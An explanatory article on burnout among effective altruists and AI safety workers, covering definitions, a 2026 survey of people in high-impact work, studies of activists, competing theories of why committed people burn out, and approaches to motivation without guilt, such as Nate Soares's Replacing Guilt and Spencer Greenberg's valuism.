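# Burnout among effective altruists and people working on AI safety

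## What is altruistic burnout, and how common is it?

Altruistic burnout is burnout in people who do their work mainly to help others. Burnout is a lasting state of exhaustion, detachment from work and a sense of ineffectiveness that follows prolonged stress at work. Effective altruists and people working on AI safety, two overlapping groups, have discussed altruistic burnout at length. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to do the most good they can, by donating to or building careers around causes such as global poverty, farmed animal welfare and pandemic prevention. AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Many people in AI safety came to it through effective altruism, and many regard AI as an existential risk, meaning it could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

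80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on careers that might do a great deal of good. Its podcast is one of the places where effective altruists and people working on AI safety talk about the strain of their work. Luisa Rodriguez, who presented an episode on the subject in June 2026, said that time spent on board games or holidays can look like time not spent reducing existential risk or helping suffering animals. She also said that the work gives people a great deal of meaning.

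### What counts as burnout

Burnout among altruists is close to the original case. The psychologist Herbert Freudenberger coined the term "burnout" in 1974 and thought that committed people who feel an inner pressure to help were most at risk, according to VICE's *When Dismantling Power Dismantles You Instead*. *Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria* (Lord, Reilly and Löffler-Stastka, 2025) describes how researchers first applied the concept to doctors, teachers and social workers, then extended it from about the 1990s to a wider range of occupations and to political activists.

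The most widely used definition of burnout is in ICD-11, the current edition of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases. It defines burnout as a syndrome that results from chronic workplace stress which a person has not managed successfully. Its three features are exhaustion, growing mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and a sense of achieving little. The organization classes burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition, and applies the term only to work. That restriction fits poorly with a movement in which many people volunteer, and researchers who study unpaid activists generally ignore it.

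The three features come from the psychologist Christina Maslach, whose questionnaire, the Maslach Burnout Inventory, measures emotional exhaustion, depersonalization (a detached or cynical attitude, originally towards the people one serves) and low personal accomplishment. Hanson (2023) summarises them in *Self-Compassion and Burnout in Socially Progressive Student Activists*: workers under chronically high stress become exhausted, stop feeling connected with what they do, and come to see their efforts as useless. The inventory gives a score for each dimension, so a researcher who wants a percentage of burned-out people has to choose a cutoff and decide whether a person must meet it on one dimension or on all of them.

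Estimates of how common burnout is can depend heavily on how researchers define it. A 2018 review in *JAMA* by Lisa Rotenstein and colleagues covered 182 studies of physicians and found at least 142 different definitions of burnout or its components. The reported share of physicians with burnout ranged from 0% to 80.5%. The rates weren't comparable even though most of the studies used some version of Maslach's inventory.

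Ordinary tiredness is easier to distinguish from burnout, at least in principle, because it passes with rest. Gorski and Erakat (2019), in *Racism, whiteness, and burnout in antiracism movements*, use "activist burnout" for stress so overwhelming that it damages a person's ability to stay involved. Lord and colleagues go further, counting activists as burned out only when the accumulated stress of their activism forces them to cut back or stop, at least for a while. Someone who has dragged themselves through a year of work they used to enjoy, without missing a day, might score high on Maslach's inventory but not meet this definition.

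The distinction between burnout and depression is less clear. Burnout is usually thought to be limited to work, while depression affects all of life, so a person with burnout might still enjoy a weekend with friends. But burned-out workers are also more likely to have depression and insomnia, as Hanson notes, and some psychologists doubt that burnout and depression are distinct conditions. Faunalytics' *Emotional Labor, Burnout, And Animal Advocacy* describes that dispute as unresolved and adds that burnout still has no agreed diagnostic criteria. A survey can therefore find a lot of burnout and very little clinical depression, or the reverse, depending on which questions it includes.

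Altruists may also depart from Maslach's pattern by feeling exhausted and ineffective but hardly detached. In many professions, burnout goes with a feeling that the work has no meaning. Hanson, reviewing interviews with activists, observes that they mostly keep believing in the cause but lose hope that their own work is advancing it. Disillusionment, the loss of belief in a cause, a method or an organisation, is different and can occur with or without exhaustion. Some people experience both. One of the five Austrian climate activists whom Lord and colleagues interviewed said he could no longer handle the pressure because he had stopped really believing in what he was doing.

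### The 2026 survey of people in high-impact work

The most direct figures for effective altruism and AI safety come from a survey that Spencer Greenberg, founder of the psychological tools website ClearerThinking.org, described on the 80,000 Hours podcast. His team surveyed people working on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and EA community building. About 60 to 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some respondents dropped out. Respondents were typically 25 to 45 years old and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

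Greenberg's team asked respondents whether they experienced psychological challenges in their work, how large these were, what kind they were, and what had helped. Respondents picked the kinds of challenges from a list, and the median respondent picked six.

| Challenge | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a private fear of not being good enough for one's position) | 60% |
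| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Interpersonal difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

About 52% said that these challenges hurt their effectiveness or productivity at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Yet very few appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depressive disorder. Rodriguez found this odd and asked whether the questionnaires might have missed something. Greenberg replied that the two disorders are particular patterns of suffering and that people can struggle a good deal without fitting either. That seems right, and it fits the table, where trouble switching off ranks first and hopelessness much lower.

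The 59% figure needs more care than the others because burnout was one item on a list and respondents supplied their own meaning for it. Greenberg said that burnout "can mean different things to different people", from a loss of motivation to feeling too stressed to function. He also described the 59% as the share with "some experience" of burnout. A researcher who was bedridden for two months in 2022 and has been well since could have ticked the box, and so could someone who had two difficult weeks in May. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people are burned out at any one time.

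If the respondents had been a random sample, the 59% result would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 percentage points with 60 answers, or 9 with 110. But they were volunteers, which is a larger problem because it could have biased the result in either direction. If people who had experienced burnout were twice as likely as others to answer a survey about psychological difficulties, a reported 59% would correspond to a true rate of about 42%. If they were half as likely to answer because they were too worn out, the true rate would be about 74%. Both assumptions are plausible. People who had burned out badly enough to leave the field were also less likely to be in the sample, which would lower the reported figure.

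Greenberg reported the results for all causes together, so the survey gives no separate rate for AI safety and can't show whether people who expect a catastrophe from AI fare worse than people who campaign for better treatment of chickens. It also can't show the work's net effect on mental health, because none of the four basic questions Greenberg listed covered improvements. Rodriguez spoke of an early period of excitement on discovering these problems, and Greenberg agreed that important work can supply meaning and a community. A person who was aimless and lonely before joining an AI safety group, and who now sleeps badly before deadlines, would appear in the table only as someone with trouble switching off.

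### What studies of activists add

Researchers have studied activists for longer than they have studied effective altruists, and the most widely circulated estimate is that 50 to 60% of activists experience burnout. Lord and colleagues repeat this estimate, citing a 2015 article by Paul Gorski and Cher Chen on activists for justice in education. That article is based on interviews with 14 people, none of whom were paid for their activism, according to a summary on the sociology website The Society Pages. Gorski and Chen wanted to know what burnout felt like, how it affected people's involvement and where they found support. Fourteen interviews can answer those questions well but cannot establish what share of all activists burn out, so any sound basis for the estimate must lie in other work. The estimate should not serve as a benchmark for the 59% in Greenberg's survey, even though 59% falls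 within its range.

Similar percentages elsewhere in this literature measure different things. Gorski went on to interview more than a hundred activists, and VICE reports that roughly half of those who had experienced burnout left their movements for good. That is the share of burned-out people who quit, so burnout itself could still be rare. George Mason University's *Mason professors delve into causes, symptoms of burnout among activists* (2016) reports that 77% of the activists in an interview study by Chen and Gorski attributed illnesses to burnout, but these activists had also already burned out. Hanson cites a study of a human rights organisation in which a third of 50 interviewees had left because of burnout, but the researcher interviewed both current and former members, so the fraction depends partly on how many former members she included.

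The interview study *Why do climate activists stay and why do they leave?* compared people who were still active with people who had dropped out. Overall, 66% named burnout or overwork as an obstacle to staying involved, including 78% of the active group and 53% of the dropouts. The dropouts were far more likely to mention disagreement with an organisation's mission (53% against 17%). The sample was small (about 35 people, judging by the percentages), and former activists may remember their exhaustion less vividly than people who are still going through it. But the results suggest that burnout doesn't explain every departure, since some people seem to have left because they were disillusioned, and many exhausted activists stayed.

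The nearest measurement with a scored questionnaire comes from disabled people who campaign for disability rights. *Burnout among disability activists in England* (Adwan-Kamara, Fialho and colleagues, 2026) used the Oldenburg Burnout Inventory, which has 16 statements about exhaustion and disengagement. Respondents say how far they agree with each one, such as that they often feel emotionally drained during their work, or that their work tasks sometimes sicken them. The researchers received 945 completed forms in the spring of 2024, most of them from bots, and ended with 134 valid respondents. The 16 answers did not fit the two expected dimensions, so the researchers kept only the eight statements in which agreement indicates burnout, and converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100.

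The average score was 74 for exhaustion and 49 for disengagement. This 25-point gap is much too large to be due to chance, and it supports Hanson's conclusion from interviews that these activists were very tired but many still wanted to go on. Adwan-Kamara and colleagues suggest that people who live with the injustice they are fighting cannot easily detach from it. An AI safety researcher who expects to be among the victims of a catastrophe might be in a similar position, but nobody has published Oldenburg scores for AI safety researchers to test this.

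The same survey also included the question "To what extent would you describe yourself as burnt out?" Eleven per cent answered "not at all", 54.5% "somewhat", 22.4% "very" and 12% "extremely". Burnout therefore affected 89% of these activists if "somewhat" counts as burnt out, or 34% if it does not. Greenberg's respondents could only tick a box, so we can't tell how many of his 59% would have chosen "somewhat". In the activist survey, people's own ratings correlated with their questionnaire scores, at 0.62 for exhaustion and 0.48 for disengagement. This supports asking people directly whether they are burnt out, as long as they can answer in degrees.

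Much of this may not apply to effective altruism. More than 40% of the disability activists had a condition that limits their energy, and they scored about 12 points higher on exhaustion than the rest. Of the 134 activists, 88% did at least some of their activism without pay, whereas Greenberg surveyed people about their work in a field. The activists were also self-selected, and Adwan-Kamara and colleagues acknowledge that this could have attracted people who were either burned out or unusually energetic. The most relevant result for a young movement is that respondents under 35 scored 18 points higher on exhaustion than those aged 55 and over, and 16 points higher on disengagement. An age difference remained after the researchers controlled for the other characteristics they had recorded. If effective altruism has a similar pattern, part of its burnout would reflect its members' youth.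 However, the older activists may be those who stayed because they never burned out.

### Is the rate higher than in similar jobs?

There is no good evidence that burnout is more common among altruists than among people of similar age in other demanding jobs. Showing that would require asking both groups the same questions, and none of these surveys did so. We can only compare separate surveys and see whether their results differ by more than the differences in their questions could explain.

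Early-career academics are the natural comparison because they too are ambitious people, selected for intellectual ability, who compete for status in jobs with weak boundaries between work and the rest of life. When the journal *Nature* surveyed about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers in 2020, 51% said they had considered leaving science because of mental health concerns related to their work. Greenberg's figure was lower, at 45%, even though it also included people who had only thought of cutting back. On this measure, people in high-impact causes look no worse than postdocs.

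In *Nature*'s 2019 survey of about 6,300 doctoral students, 49% agreed that their university had a culture of long hours, sometimes including work through the night. That figure is only loosely comparable to the 68% of Greenberg's respondents who had trouble switching off. The students were describing their university, and someone who works normal hours can still have trouble switching off.

Data on clinical symptoms suggest that doctoral students are worse off than Greenberg's respondents, but the comparison is weak. A 2021 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Emily Satinsky and colleagues found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24% of doctoral students and of anxiety in 17%. Greenberg reported that very few of his respondents appeared to have either disorder, but he gave no percentage, and the proportion who screen positive depends on the test's threshold.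 The 29% of his respondents who ticked "hopelessness or depression" should not be used instead, because ticking an item on a list of difficulties is a much lower bar than reporting a set of symptoms over several weeks.

Academia is also a low standard to match. Doctoral students and postdocs are known for poor mental health, which people usually attribute to low pay and a shortage of permanent posts, so a field that only matches them has a problem. One could argue that, because AI safety has more money, similar levels of distress point to a special burden in thinking about catastrophe, but this depends on how secure the jobs are. Much of the field works on short grants or fellowships of a few months and then has to apply again, so these people may share postdocs' job insecurity as well as their survey results.

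## Why do people burn out on work they believe in?

Effective altruists who have burned out, or have watched friends burn out, have proposed several explanations besides job insecurity and the fear of catastrophe. Some of these people deny that long hours are the main cause. Their theories are based on personal experience and conversations, and nobody has tested them against one another. But they make different predictions, and the 2026 survey and the research on activists give some indication of which are right.

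### Neglected values

In *My Model Of EA Burnout* (2023), Logan Strohl argues that effective altruists usually burn out because they spend years serving the values they think they should have and neglect the ones they actually have. Strohl defines a value as a drive that gets a person to choose one action over another. Someone who values comfort, for example, needs no persuading to stay in and watch a film on a cold, wet day.

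Strohl's example is a person who really values eleven things: novelty, beauty, excitement, comfort, growth, abundance, power, accuracy, social harmony, personal longevity and the wellbeing of others. This person learns that a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI might soon kill everyone. Out of fear, they focus on the wellbeing of others and personal longevity. They reason that their other values can't be satisfied either if humanity dies out, so preventing that has to come first. Surrounded by people who think the same way, they adopt a new list of values: impact, calibration (having the right degree of confidence in one's beliefs), openness, collaboration, empiricism, the wellbeing of others and personal longevity.

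Only two values appear on both lists. Strohl pairs three others (power with impact, social harmony with collaboration, accuracy with empiricism) but warns that the new value may not satisfy the old one. For example, someone who collaborates because it is effective may not get the pleasure of being on good terms with people. Strohl names no counterpart for abundance, novelty, beauty, growth, comfort or excitement. Over a couple of years the person changes career, friends and hobbies, and gives up designing computer games, which offered novelty and beauty but did not save the world. Eventually they can hardly act, even with friends, and panic when they think about work. These symptoms are closer to depression than to burnout as the World Health Organization defines it.

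If Strohl is right, burnout should depend less on people's hours than on whether their lives let them act on what really drives them. A holiday should do little for someone who returns to the same life. This theory is hard to test because nobody knows a person's true values beforehand, and after a breakdown, observers can easily conclude that the person never really cared about calibration. Researchers could test it fairly by asking people what they enjoy before they start a job and then seeing who burns out, but there seems to be no such study of effective altruists.

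Lord and colleagues interviewed an Austrian climate activist, under the pseudonym Lilly, whose experience partly fits the theory. She now does only what she enjoys, because she cannot organise otherwise. But she had always enjoyed organising, and said she stopped enjoying it because she did too much of it. The amount of work, rather than the kind, seems to have been the problem.

### Responsibility without power

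One reader of Strohl's post replied that burnout often comes from a mismatch between responsibility and power. The more responsible people feel for an outcome, the more they need to be able to affect it, or their efforts will seem pointless. Many effective altruists believe in "heroic responsibility", the idea that anyone who sees a problem should make sure it gets solved rather than count on others to do their part. The reader admired this attitude but thought it could break people who had not accepted failure as a normal part of life. Strohl agreed that this was almost certainly part of the explanation but could not quite see the mechanism, and added a note to the post saying that the model was incomplete.

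In occupational research, Robert Karasek proposed a similar theory in 1979, that jobs are most stressful when they combine heavy demands with little control. He found this pattern in surveys of American and Swedish workers. Karasek defined control as having a say over one's own tasks and the chance to use one's skills. A waiter in a busy restaurant has little of either. Many AI safety researchers have plenty of both but almost no influence over whether companies build dangerous systems, a kind of control that the theory doesn't cover.

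The Austrian activists also had plenty of control over their tasks, but this didn't protect them from burnout. Rose, who had lived in a protest camp, said she burned out partly because activists are their own bosses and nobody tells them they have done enough. But the activists lacked power over the result. Lilly described some people driving blindly towards an abyss while others shouted at them to stop, and nothing happened. Four of the five complained that too few people would share the work. Sunny reasoned that if her group stayed at 20 people, the workload would never shrink. Powerlessness and overwork occurred together in these accounts, so the interviews can't show which did more damage.

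### Lack of hope

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* claims that burnout and depression in AI safety usually come from a lack of hope, not from overwork. Effective altruists often choose projects by expected value, which is the size of a payoff multiplied by its probability. A project with a 2% chance of preventing a catastrophe could therefore be the best one available, even though it would fail 49 times out of 50. According to the post, people did not evolve to find such odds motivating, and staying motivated is even harder when they expect failure to kill them.

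The post's main evidence is that many people take weeks or months off and come back to the same problem. But this shows only that rest did not cure them, since someone who went back to a job that neglected most of their values, or to the same 70-hour week, would probably relapse too.

The 2026 survey is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the claim, that hopelessness explains most burnout. Trouble switching off was more than twice as common as "hopelessness or depression", and burnout was slightly more than twice as common. Even if everyone who reported hopelessness also reported burnout, at least half of those who reported burnout did not report hopelessness. The survey isn't decisive, because it also covered people working on other causes, and a researcher who gives her project a 3% chance of working might not describe herself as hopeless.

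Hopelessness can also be a symptom of depression, and the post suggests two ways to tell whether it is. People who feel hopeless about most of their plans, including those unrelated to AI, probably have a mood problem that affects their view of AI safety. And if someone has thought the odds were poor for years and felt fine, their recent misery probably has another cause. The second check seems less reliable, because a belief that didn't bother someone for years might still wear them down eventually.

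### Being unable to leave

Stefan Torges (2026), in *You're not burning out because you're tired*, asks why some people stay in a draining job until they collapse, when most complain for a while and then look for another one. He thinks people become drained when they put more into their work than they get back in meaning, autonomy, companionship and praise, so one person can thrive on 70 hours a week while 35 hours wear another out. But in his view this seldom becomes serious burnout unless something stops the person from leaving.

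Sometimes people stay in a job that is burning them out because they need the money or have dependants. Torges argues that in effective altruism, the obstacle to leaving is more often identity. People believe their work could do so much good that it justifies any personal sacrifice. Their colleagues call them crucial to the mission, and they conclude that leaving would be a betrayal. Many joined when they were young and impressionable. They have also learned to trust arguments over feelings, which makes it easier to dismiss their own unhappiness.

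Torges's decline lasted about two years. Things improved a little, got worse and improved again, and leaving never felt clearly right. Then one day he came into the office and could not work at all. He could form the intention to work but could not act on it. While he was recovering, he passed the time with chess, YouTube and video games, and when his partner asked him to take down the bins and wash the dishes by evening, it felt like a major undertaking.

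The Austrian interviews fit this account well. Hazel turned down colleagues' offers to take over some tasks, explaining that they defined themselves "100 percent by what I do". Rose missed the other activists so much that she wanted to go back to meetings she knew would stress her. Beppo kept going despite his doubts because he thought nobody else could do his job, and left once several teammates were doing it well. However, Lord and colleagues recruited only people who had burned out. Many activists may be just as attached to their work without burning out, and this study would miss them.

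Torges's theory can explain how a bad job turns into a breakdown, but other theories are needed to explain what made the job bad.

### Extreme stakes or ordinary working conditions?

Effective altruists disagree about whether the stakes of AI safety make the work especially hard on people. Sceptics blame the same pressures that wear down early-career academics, such as long hours, perfectionism and short-term contracts. They add that people have a motive to blame the stakes instead, because that explanation is more flattering.

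Many AI safety jobs are insecure, so distress among people in the field need not come from the subject itself, even though the field is better funded than others with similar distress. One estimate put the number of full-time-equivalent staff at self-described AI safety organisations at about 1,100 in 2025, while people who run training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the second counts places over a whole year and many are short or part-time, but temporary work is clearly a large part of the field. MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and more recently 4 to 7%. It followed up one cohort of 18 people five months after their extension ended and found that three were at established organisations and three were unemployed. Most of the others were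 doing independent research or PhDs.

So the comparison with academia can't show whether job insecurity or the stakes are to blame. It would be better to compare people within AI safety. If insecurity is to blame, people should feel better once they get a permanent post. If the stakes are to blame, permanent staff should suffer too, and those who think a catastrophe is most likely should suffer most. Greenberg reported neither comparison.

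Burnout also affects people who work on AI harms other than extinction. Margaret Mitchell founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team, part of a field that deals largely with problems such as discrimination by existing systems. *Responsible AI has a burnout problem* (Heikkilä, 2022) reports that after two years at the company she was having regular breakdowns, and that she eventually took medical leave for stress. Abhishek Gupta, founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, told Heikkilä that burnout was becoming more common in such teams. Mitchell was working for one of the world's richest companies, so short grants can't explain her case either.

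High stakes may contribute to burnout mainly by making ordinary problems worse. In the summer of 2026, the Generator Residency took place at Constellation, a San Francisco Bay Area workplace shared by many AI safety organisations. One resident arrived well connected and fairly sure of making a major life change to work in the field, but burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career. Workload alone did not seem to explain it. The resident already had trouble separating work from private life, and in the Bay Area colleagues talked about AI over lunch, housemates worked on it and it came up again at evening events. A senior programme manager suggested that people in AI safety can burn out without working the longest hours because the moral stakes always give them another reason to keep going. On this view, the stakes add to the difficulty of switching off, which was the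 most common complaint in Greenberg's survey.

Some problems at Generator were more mundane. Several residents were surprised by unclear expectations and poor communication from senior people they worked with. These are one participant's impressions from one summer, and that participant also thought Generator might be unusually intense.

A psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety has described six typical patients, with details changed to protect their identities. Only one burns out, a student who thinks about AI safety all the time, works harder than ever and becomes depressed when he can no longer keep it up. Among the others, an engineer quits a company that fights ageing because he expects AI either to solve the problem or to kill everyone, and he wonders whether flossing is still worthwhile. A woman becomes more anxious because her therapist treats her fear of AI as irrational.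 A graduate gives up on the field after every organisation he applies to rejects him. The engineer's and the woman's troubles are hard to imagine without extreme stakes, but the graduate's story could come from any competitive profession. The psychotherapist gives no numbers, so the cases don't show how common each problem is.

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced models, reportedly struggled with both workload and alarm about AI. The Financial Times reported on 22 September 2026 that several employees had taken leave or received counselling because of psychological difficulties, according to Lee Won-ji's *Are We Making a Monster?* (2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times. Four people familiar with the matter cited intense testing before the release of new models and the speed at which the technology was spreading and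 improving. These two causes would be hard to separate, since faster progress also means more models to test.

### Disillusionment and resignation on principle

Disillusionment can lead to burnout. Beppo found the stress unbearable only after he came to doubt that confrontational protest was right for him. He compared conviction and pressure to the two sides of a scale, where enough conviction lets someone put up with a great deal of pressure, at least for a while. Near the end he took a holiday and came back with more energy, but one full day of meetings and emails exhausted him again, and he quit. For Lilly, though, overwork came first and the loss of enjoyment followed.

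People can also leave because they object to what their employer is doing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

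After he quit, he published a long warning that reached more than 100 million people, and gave interviews about it. Someone who had lost the energy to care would be unlikely to do that, although he may have been tired as well. This is better evidence that he left on principle than his giving up the shares, because a badly burned-out person might also quit two months before a payout.

His belief that the danger was great does not fully explain why he left, either. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Yet Hubinger had not resigned. He said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he believed it was trying its best.

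One way to distinguish these cases is to ask what would bring the person back. Rest and a better job might be enough for someone who is burned out. Beppo would have to believe in the protests again, and Coxon would presumably want Anthropic to stop racing. Surveys rarely include this question, so the 45% of Greenberg's respondents who had considered cutting back or leaving could include people in all three situations.

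## Can people stay motivated without guilt or dread?

People who believe the stakes are high can drive themselves by feeling guilty whenever they stop working, or by dwelling on what will happen if nobody solves the problem. Both guilt and anxiety were common among Greenberg's respondents. The best-known attempt to find a better motive is *Replacing Guilt*, a series of about forty essays by Nate Soares, who later became president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. In the essay *Replacing guilt* (2015), Soares calls guilt an unhealthy and inefficient motive that is especially common among effective altruists. Some people exhaust themselves because they would feel guilty if they stopped sooner. He wants them to work because they care about the result.

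### How Soares proposes to replace guilt

Soares starts with people who feel vaguely guilty after twelve hours of video games but can't name anything they would rather have done. He thinks many of them have half persuaded themselves that nothing matters, or that people only ever act selfishly. In response, he imagines a psychologist who offers you a dollar to let them shoot your dog, and who will then alter your memory and perceptions so that you still see the dog as if it were alive. Most people refuse, so they must care about something besides their own experiences. Soares advises people who feel listless to imagine being omnipotent, ask what they would change, and notice which answers move them. He warns that this may hurt at first, because someone who has found a cause can feel guilty about neglecting it, but he considers specific guilt easier to deal with than vague guilt.

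Soares also argues against relying on the word "should". A sick person who thinks "I should go to the pharmacy" has left herself two options, to go or to be a bad person. If she thinks instead that medicine would make her feel better at work, she can weigh that against the trouble of getting it. Soares recommends never doing anything merely because one "should". When a friend objected that her room would then never get cleaned, he replied that either she would discover she didn't mind the mess, or the part of her that minded would find a time to clean. Likewise, someone torn between buying an ice cream and giving the money to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, may find that they want both and can then compare them. Soares concedes that some people would give less. He expects charity to lose more from people who come to resent their altruism as an outside obligation,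 but he has no figures for this.

Soares thinks most guilt comes from deciding what you want to do and then not doing it. He compares guilt to a threat, which succeeds when nobody has to carry it out. Guilt about kidnapping babies works very well, since hardly anyone does it. But if someone feels guilty after a Netflix binge every weekend, the guilt isn't stopping the binges. Soares would treat the pattern as an experiment, writing down what came before each binge, changing something, and seeing whether it helps. He would keep only a brief pang of guilt. He once came home two hours late for an evening with his girlfriend, without having called, and found her worried. He thinks the shock taught him what he needed to learn and days of regret would have added nothing.

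A later group of essays is about living in a world that contains enormous suffering and may end badly. Soares advises people to match their mood to the task in front of them, stern when the work is hard and cheerful at a picnic, though many feel obliged to be as grim as the news. He jokes that a person's "grim-o-meter" has only about seven settings, far too few to represent the fate of billions. When people pass a beggar and feel the urge to look away or make excuses, he suggests that they notice the urge, stay with the pain, and let it strengthen their resolve to change things.

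The last essays describe how to act once the guilt has gone. Soares holds that outcomes are what count in the end, however hard anyone tried, so a past failure matters only for what it can teach about the next decision. One of his simple techniques is to list the things a project obviously needs and then make sure to do them.

Suppose an AI safety researcher closes her laptop at seven with some energy left and feels guilty. She already has a cause she cares about. Instead of telling herself "I should keep working", she compares her options. If she works until ten, she will finish an analysis tonight instead of tomorrow morning, but she will miss dinner with a friend and sleep badly. She chooses dinner. If the guilt returns every evening, she can record for a month when she stopped and how much she did the next day. She may find that she gets little done the morning after most late nights.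 Over dinner she hears about an alarming new AI model. The world may be in more danger than she thought, but she can't reduce that danger from the restaurant, so she may as well enjoy the meal. In the morning she returns to the analysis and works out what still needs to be done.

The method doesn't guarantee her a free evening, because her records might show that she does her best work after eight without harm. Soares would then presumably tell her to carry on, since he declines to recommend a 40-hour week and asks only that people pace themselves.

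A person may also find that no amount of work relieves the guilt. Rodriguez feels that if she isn't exhausted at the end of a workday, she could obviously do a bit more. The clinical psychologist she interviewed in *Hannah Boettcher on the mental health challenges* (Rodriguez, Moore and Harris, 2023) also struggles with the belief that any unused capacity is a moral error. Boettcher answers that people who immediately use all their spare energy are only ever just about all right, and risk needing a long break. She occasionally tries living by that belief and feels worse. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Guilt that doesn't track performance* suggests checking whether the guilt has shrunk at all after a full day on something important. If it hasn't, it is a poor guide to whether the person has done enough.

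### Does guilt get more done?

Partway through the series, Soares reported that three people had told him he had broken their motivation. One cared less about their work, one could no longer force themselves to do it, and one could no longer motivate themselves with guilt. He replied that he had partly intended this, because he thinks guilt does harm in the long run, but that he still had to replace it. The remaining essays would offer a different way of looking at the world, without new duties. Readers who absorb the first half but get nothing from the second may therefore lose their old motivation without gaining a new one. Soares expects most people who stop forcing themselves to come back stronger, perhaps after a period of self-indulgence. By his reasoning, those who never come back may not have cared much about helping others, which makes his prediction hard to refute.

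Greenberg is more cautious. He told 80,000 Hours that beating oneself up often does produce results, but that it does tremendous psychological harm and sometimes leads to burnout later. He borrows the term "dirty fuel" for this from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his own podcast. People pick up the habit because it works, and they fear they would achieve nothing without it. Greenberg therefore suggests first testing other motives on small things, such as learning a subject out of curiosity or doing a task with a friend, to see whether they work as well. Someone who did this before dropping their obligations would be less likely to end up like Soares's three readers.

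The blogger acotra raises a more basic challenge in *The missing mood about EA guilt*. She works a good deal more than forty hours a week out of a sense of moral obligation, and thinks that without it she would have a more relaxed occupation, such as "pilates mom". She adds that the only people she has seen insist that guilt just gets in the way are men. Her main argument is that critics of guilt would tell a man who hits his children to stop, rather than invite him to explore his true values. She argues that they must therefore be assuming that doing as much good as possible with one's career isn't a moral requirement of that kind. She wants them to say so openly, because otherwise they are like an atheist who counsels a Catholic priest about his lust without mentioning that he thinks Catholicism is false.

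She is right that Soares takes a side in ethics when he tells people to drop their obligations. But her own case fits his comparison with threats rather well, because her sense of obligation mostly keeps her working and she spends little energy feeling guilty these days. Accepting a duty also doesn't settle how much work it demands. She argues that a deserter deserves to feel guilty, even though most people never enlist. But the researcher who went to dinner at seven is more like a soldier who sleeps than one who deserts.

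Nobody appears to have tested whether reading Soares's *Replacing Guilt* makes people happier or more productive, but psychologists have tested related ideas. Self-determination theory, a leading theory of motivation, treats working to avoid guilt or shame as a form of pressure, even though it comes from within. In 2021, Anja Van den Broeck and colleagues pooled studies of workers and found that this motive was associated with both good and bad outcomes. Believing the work was important predicted performance better than enjoying it did, while enjoyment better predicted wellbeing. Soares calls his alternative to guilt "intrinsic motivation", a term psychologists usually reserve for enjoyment, but he mostly means caring about the result, so the findings on performance support his approach.

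People can care about the result and still be unable to stop working. Robert Vallerand and colleagues call this obsessive passion and contrast it with harmonious passion, which leaves room for the rest of life. In a 2010 paper they followed 258 nurses in Quebec for six months. Obsessive passion predicted growing conflict between work and other activities, which in turn predicted rising burnout. Harmonious passion predicted less conflict and more satisfaction. Ariane St-Louis and colleagues (2016) found that volunteers with an obsessive passion for their cause were more prone to neglect themselves and get injured. Soares's last essays praise desperation and recklessness, which he calls dubious virtues, so a reader could lose all their guilt and still become obsessive.

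Boettcher says that self-compassion improves performance more than self-criticism does, though she names no study. Experiments by Juliana Breines and Serena Chen (2012) give her claim some support. Students who had done badly on a hard vocabulary test studied longer for a second one if the researchers had encouraged them to be kind to themselves about it. In another experiment, students who took a compassionate view of something they felt guilty about were more motivated to make amends. These results are evidence against the fear that people who are kind to themselves will slack off, but brief exercises with students can't show what happens ten years into a career.

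### The magic dial and valuism

Rodriguez told Greenberg that she was still drawn to the idea that constant fear is the correct response to existential risk. He asked her where she would set a magic dial that controlled how much fear she felt. The question comes from David Burns, who helped popularise cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured therapy that changes unhelpful thoughts and habits. Burns had noticed that some patients resisted treatment because they thought the therapist wanted to remove all their fear, which seemed wrong to them. Rodriguez said she would turn hers way down, though not all the way. The question separates the size of the danger from the amount of fear that is useful, so she could want less fear without believing that the world was any safer.

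Greenberg would ask the same about guilt, and also whether the person has really done anything wrong, such as whether an 80-hour week is morally required. The answers depend on what people believe guilt does for them. acotra says that guilt has caused some of the most painful experiences of her life but that she still wouldn't become someone who doesn't feel it, so she might not reduce her guilt even if she could do so at will. Nobody can simply choose how much fear to feel, so people who want less of it must still find some way to reduce it.

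Greenberg's wider answer is a philosophy of life he calls valuism. Valuists work out what they value for its own sake, as opposed to things like a car that they want for freedom or status, and then try to balance those values. Reducing suffering may be one of them, alongside love, pleasure and honesty. Greenberg thinks that people feel a stronger pull over time toward the values they neglect, and that this neglect is one cause of burnout, much as Strohl argued. When values conflict, he varies the details of the case until the answer is obvious. Suppose a friend has written a terrible play and hopes to hear that you loved it. Greenberg would spare the friend the truth if it would leave them unable to function for a month, but not if doing so took five minutes of invented detail. Most real cases fall between these extremes, but considering the extremes helps people see which choice they lean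 toward.

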